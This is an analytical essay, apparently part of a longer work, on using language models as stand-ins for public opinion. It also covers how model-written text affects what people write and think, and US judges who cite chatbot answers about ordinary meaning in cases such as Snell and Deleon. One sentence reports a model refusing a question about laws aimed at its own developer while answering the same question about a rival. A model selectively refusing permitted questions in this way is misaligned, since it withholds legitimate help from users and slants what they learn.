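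To pilot a questionnaire on a model, researchers need it to misunderstand questions in the ways people do. A model can point out an ambiguity, such as whether reading in church includes reading hymns, but a question that every model understands may still confuse people. The example of the 33 partisans also shows why researchers shouldn't use simulated answers to decide how many people to interview.

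Researchers can also use a model to study the text it learned from. Their claims are then about what the writers said, so the writers don't have to resemble the public. But researchers need to know what was in the training data, and they need to use a base model because alignment training adds other people's judgments. Few models meet both conditions, and for those that do, researchers can check their results by searching the training text.

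Using a model to estimate what a population thinks requires the most evidence that its answers are accurate. Good results on earlier questions help, but opinions change and accuracy varies by subject, as the 2020 election and the Taiwanese survey showed. If others will rely on the estimate, the researcher needs a random sample of people who answered that question. Publishing the estimate from human answers alone beside the one that also uses model answers would let readers see how much the model changed the result.

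### How models affect what people write and think

All of these methods treat society as separate from the models, but people now write with language models. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) collect several estimates of how much they do so in *Technohybridism*. One study estimated that writers had used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Another estimated that about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases was written with a model's help by late 2024, and up to 24% of the text in companies' press releases. These estimates rely on changes in vocabulary across many texts, so they can't show which texts a model helped to write.

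Experiments have also found that models affect what people say. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about a contested question with a model that favoured one side. The model changed both the arguments they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. In other experiments, people who wrote with a model's help produced more similar texts, and suggestions from a model moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they don't show whether the effects persist or have changed any social norm.

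Text that models write can also end up in the training data of later models. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues found that when they repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones, rare content disappeared. Rare content can be lost by chance. Suppose that 1% of a model's texts express some view, and that the next model learns only from 100 of those texts, picked at random. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 expresses the view, in which case the next model can't learn it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided this collapse when the researchers added the new text to the original human text instead of replacing it.

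Developers still use human text, so the extreme result may never occur in practice. But the mixture of human and model-written text is a problem for anyone who uses recent text, or a model trained on it, to study what people think. If a reason becomes more common in text after 2022, people may have come to find it more convincing, or they may have accepted it from a chatbot while drafting. Word counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

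## Model answers as evidence in court

Judges often have to decide what ordinary people mean by a word or consider reasonable, but they rarely survey anyone to find out. Since 2024 a few American judges have asked chatbots. The stakes are higher than in most research, because the answer can affect whether an insurer pays or how long someone spends in prison.

### Two standards that refer to ordinary people

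According to *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023), perhaps the most fundamental principle of legal interpretation is the presumption that legal terms have their general, non-technical meaning. Colorado courts, for example, read an insurance policy as a person of ordinary intelligence would, and usually resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour (*The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, Colorado Lawyer, 2026).

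US courts have no shared, coherent account of ordinary meaning, as Mouritsen points out in *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*. It could be what a word means on its own or what people would understand by it in a particular rule. In a well-known puzzle, a railway requires tickets for animals, and a teacher boards with a basket of live snails. Passengers may agree that snails are animals and still be surprised if the conductor charges for them. Some scholars reject ordinary meaning as a standard altogether. Neibart (2026), in *Lawyer's Meaning is Lawful Meaning*, argues that a statute means what lawyers take it to mean, which would make public understanding irrelevant.

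Reasonableness refers to ordinary people less directly. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a spill in a grocery store. The law requires the store to take reasonable care in cleaning it up, rather than setting a fixed limit such as three minutes. What counts as reasonable could depend on how long stores usually take or on how long they should take. In a 2018 survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, people's idea of a reasonable amount tended to fall between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal. Judgments of reasonableness therefore seem to combine descriptive and injunctive norms. Some legal uses of the word, such as "unreasonable" restraints of trade in antitrust law, aren't meant to follow lay opinion.

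### What Judge Newsom asked

James Snell's insurer refused to cover a lawsuit over a child's injury on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. His policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer because Snell had denied in his application that he did any work on recreational equipment. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion discussing chatbots' answers about the meaning of "landscaping". Those answers didn't affect the outcome, because the ruling didn't depend on the word's meaning.

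Newsom had found the dictionaries unhelpful because some definitions seemed to exclude walkways and others excluded regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement. A clerk therefore asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It answered that the word refers to altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT said it can be. Google's Bard gave a similar definition but said the answer about the trampoline depended on how broadly one defines the word.

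Newsom argues that these answers are relevant because models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, from novels and dissertations to comment threads, and so can predict how people generally use words. He proposes using them as datapoints alongside dictionaries, not as a way to decide cases. They are inexpensive to obtain, and a judge can publish the questions and answers in full, whereas judges seldom explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. He concedes that models invent facts, that their training text leaves out offline speech, and that lawyers might search for a wording that gives the answer they want. He recommends trying several prompts and models and reporting the range of results.

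A footnote in the same opinion gives an example of a model omitting a regional meaning. In the southern and midland United States, "toboggan" can mean a knitted cap, but when Newsom's chambers asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, it mentioned only the sled. Newsom advises supplying context, but that helps only a judge who already suspects that a regional meaning exists.

Newsom returned to the idea in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024). A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and the sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a victim was "physically restrained". Precedent required the court to apply the increase, although Newsom thought the precedent was wrong. Dictionaries rarely define whole phrases, so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude what "physically restrained" means. When he repeated the question to Claude, the wording of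 the answer changed slightly. This worried him, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, each time in a new chat.

All 30 answers described restraint by bodily contact or by some object or barrier, which Newsom calls their common core. He came to see the small variations as an advantage, because a survey of every speaker of American English would also produce answers that differed in detail but shared a core.

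The comparison with a survey is weak because a model's repeated answers vary through random choice among likely words, not through differences between people. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Newsom's clerk set it to zero for one query, which removes most of the variation. Because users can change the amount of variation, it can't measure how far the public agrees. Thirty similar answers don't show that people agree either, since models often give the same answer repeatedly to questions that divide people.

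The definitions also don't settle whether pointing a gun at the cashier counts as physical restraint, which is the hard part of the case. Judges who agree on a general definition might still disagree about that. In another opinion in *Deleon*, Judge Robin Rosenbaum counted at least five federal appeals courts that require something more physical and five, including the Eleventh Circuit, that don't.

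The judges in *Ross v. United States*, a case in the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, disagreed about whether to use ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge. The majority rejected it as unreliable, a concurring judge was optimistic about courts using such tools if they could solve the security and privacy problems, and a dissenting judge cited ChatGPT's answers in support. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) describes the three opinions.

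### Objections and replies

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that using a chatbot's answers as evidence of what a word means has two gaps. The first is reliability. If small changes to a prompt can reverse the answer, asking a chatbot is like running a survey with one respondent and improvised questions. The second is whether the method measures the right thing. A perfectly conducted survey of people who buy breakfast cereal would show how hot they think the sun's surface is, but not how hot it is. Similarly, a model could give the same definition every time without that definition matching how people understand the word.

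Newsom's argument from training data doesn't close the second gap. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, note that OpenAI has said too little about ChatGPT's training data for anyone to know whose language it represents. They add that even representative data wouldn't answer the question in *Snell*. A model might also learn a definition mainly from dictionaries and websites that explain words, and its answer would then be closer to a summary of those sources than to independent evidence of usage.

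Curl and colleagues object that private companies shape the answers. They argue that alignment training moves a model's language away from ordinary usage, and they attribute ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to training data from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English. They also worry that companies could influence the answers deliberately. When they asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of laws that could inspire a law aimed at companies like OpenAI, it refused, but it answered the same question about Anthropic.

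One refusal is weak evidence of a motive, and nobody has shown that a company altered a model to win a case. Newsom thinks companies are unlikely to corrupt their own products for that purpose, and that asking several models would reduce the risk. This reasonably addresses the fear of tampering by one company, but it doesn't help with choices that many companies share, such as training models to be cautious and neutral.

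Newsom also replies that existing tools have similar faults. Judges can pick the dictionary definition that suits them, and few people know how editors write the definitions. Curl and colleagues answer that a judge who consults a dictionary won't find whether a trampoline is landscaping, and so still has to decide. They also reject the comparison with a law clerk, because judges choose and supervise their clerks but have no control over a company's model.

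Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, raise a different objection, which would apply even if a model closely matched public opinion. They argue that deciding what a law requires involves value judgments, and that a poll, real or simulated, has no democratic authority to make them. This is an objection to treating ordinary meaning as a purely empirical question, so it also applies to surveys of people.

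### Testing models on insurance disputes

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers were reliable and whether they matched people's. The study used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In an earlier study, more than 1,300 American native English speakers had judged whether the policies covered the losses, with about 30 judgments per scenario. The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings. Some reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was, or was not, covered.

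In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both verdicts at least once. For two versions of Llama 70B, changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of verdicts in favour of coverage by 44 and 46 percentage points. A lawyer could exploit this. With the plainest wording, three small models gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios.

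The figure of 2,061 makes the best model look less consistent than it was. A model counts as inconsistent on a scenario if its verdict differs in just one of the nine wordings, and one wording asked whether the model disagreed that someone was *not* covered, which would confuse many people too. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 of the 138 scenarios. The study has no figures for how consistently people would answer all nine.

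GPT-4 also came closest to people's judgments. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought a loss was covered. With a cut-off fitted to the human answers, it identified the majority's verdict 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. Some of its errors were large. In one scenario, a policy covers a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source, and a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint and the tub cracks. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the loss was covered.

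Most of the 15 models were small, and many had little or no alignment training. Larger models did better, so current chatbots probably would too. Pruss and Allen mention more favourable earlier tests, in which models' answers about what counts as a vehicle correlated with a survey of 2,800 people. One of these tests asked a model what percentage of the public would call each object a vehicle. That seems a better question for a court than asking the model for its own answer, because the court wants to know how the public understands the word.

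### Twenty-six models on what is reasonable

In a Duke University study, Patel and colleagues recruited 500 people online and asked them 25 questions with numerical answers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. About half gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. Then 26 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all released in 2024 or 2025, answered each question 20 times, giving the reasonable amount without an explanation.

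The spread of the models' answers differed significantly from people's on 20 questions, and the whole distribution differed on 23. To find out whether models tended to give higher or lower numbers, the researchers estimated

$$p = P(M>H) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(M=H)$$

where *M* is a randomly chosen model answer and *H* a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 means that neither tends to be higher. There was a significant tendency on 19 questions, but *p* was above 0.8 or below 0.2 on only four. The significance tests treat the roughly 500 model answers to each question as independent, although 20 came from each model, so the size of a difference is a better guide than its significance.

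The table gives the medians for six of the questions on which the groups differed.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
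| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Time an employer can bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that models track human judgments fairly well and that no median was wildly different. That is reasonable for many questions, including those on construction delays and inappropriate comments at work, where no test showed a difference. It is too generous for immigrant detention, where the models' median was nine times the human median.

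The researchers suggest that models may favour governments and corporations, but they didn't design the questions to test this and didn't ask about participants' politics. The models may instead have been repeating existing law. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice, which is what nearly all the models answered. The researchers think training text is unlikely to contain the answers to questions about reasonableness, but it does contain numbers like these.

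The researchers say that models treated a standard like a rule when answering the landlord question. The price of a demonstration permit is another example. At least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while people's answers were typically $75 away from their own median. But of the 22 questions for which the study lists typical distances from the median, models clustered more tightly on only 13. People clustered more tightly on five, and four were ties. On immigrant detention, the typical distance was 60 days for models and eight for people. Disagreement among models was therefore a poor guide to disagreement among people, since it could be either lower or higher.

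The models' answers leaned modestly toward those of some demographic groups. The researchers compared the models' pattern of answers across all 25 questions with simulated patterns assembled from each group's answers. The models' answers were closer to those of men than of women, and to those of white, older and more educated people than of others. The differences ranged from 0.10 standard deviations for gender to 0.25 for education. At 0.25, a random simulated pattern from the more educated group would be closer to the models' pattern than one from the less educated group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no leaning. The groups themselves differed significantly on only three questions.

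### What agreement among models is worth

Newsom recommends using several models, partly to check that their results are consistent. Comparing models can catch an error that only one of them makes, but their agreement is much weaker evidence of what the public thinks, because models share many of their errors. If someone had asked the Duke study's 26 models about a landlord's notice, their near-unanimous answer of 24 hours would have looked like overwhelming evidence of a shared public view. But the answer could equally have come from a shared source, such as state laws or websites that summarise them.

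Agreement is informative only if models agree less often when the public is divided. Suppose that three models agree on 90% of the terms that people understand in one way and on 70% of the terms that divide people, and that a judge thinks both kinds of term are equally likely. After seeing the models agree, the judge should put the chance of a common understanding at

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.7} \approx 56\%$$

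which is barely more than the 50% the judge started with. If the models agreed on only 10% of the divisive terms, the same agreement would raise the chance to 90%. The percentages are invented, and no court has the real ones for the models it might consult.

### What would count as validation

Researchers could test whether models' answers match how people understand disputed terms. They would take terms from real disputes, survey people about each one, and compare the results with models' answers to prompts chosen in advance. The test would have to include many close cases, because parties seldom litigate a meaning that everyone shares. The survey results should be unpublished when the models are trained. The models should also have to beat simple alternatives, such as using a dictionary or always giving the more common verdict. Even then, good results would apply only to the tested versions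 of the models and to similar terms. A statute from 1964 would raise the further problem of what its words meant at the time.

Grimmelmann and colleagues compare the method with trademark surveys, which courts have come to accept, and with corpus linguistics, the study of word use in large collections of text, which has yet to gain acceptance. Newsom considers surveys of ordinary people wildly impractical for judges, but validating a model doesn't require a new survey for every case, and surveys can be cheap. Participants in the Duke study took under seven minutes on average and earned $12.57 an hour, so paying all 500 cost about $700. A survey for use in court would cost more because it would need a better sample and an expert to defend it, but that might still be a small expense in a large insurance claim.

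The choice of question also matters. In *Snell*, Newsom concluded that judges should ask models for a general definition rather than ask whether a trampoline is landscaping. Colorado Lawyer reports that in a 2026 article with his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick, he distinguishes a word's ordinary meaning from people's ordinary understanding of it in context, and suggests that models may help with the latter. A good definition isn't enough to show that a model can do this, so models would need testing on applied cases, such as the bathtub of paint.

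Federal rules don't yet require any of this specifically. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to advance it and to study a revised draft instead. That draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. It would also require notice to the other side. Some commenters had argued that unbiased validation tests could replace the expert. The committee overseeing the rules sent the proposal back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

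The draft rule covers evidence that a party offers at trial. It probably wouldn't apply to a judge who privately asks a chatbot what a statute means, because the judge is interpreting the law rather than admitting evidence. The parties might never learn of the question unless the judge published it, as Newsom did.
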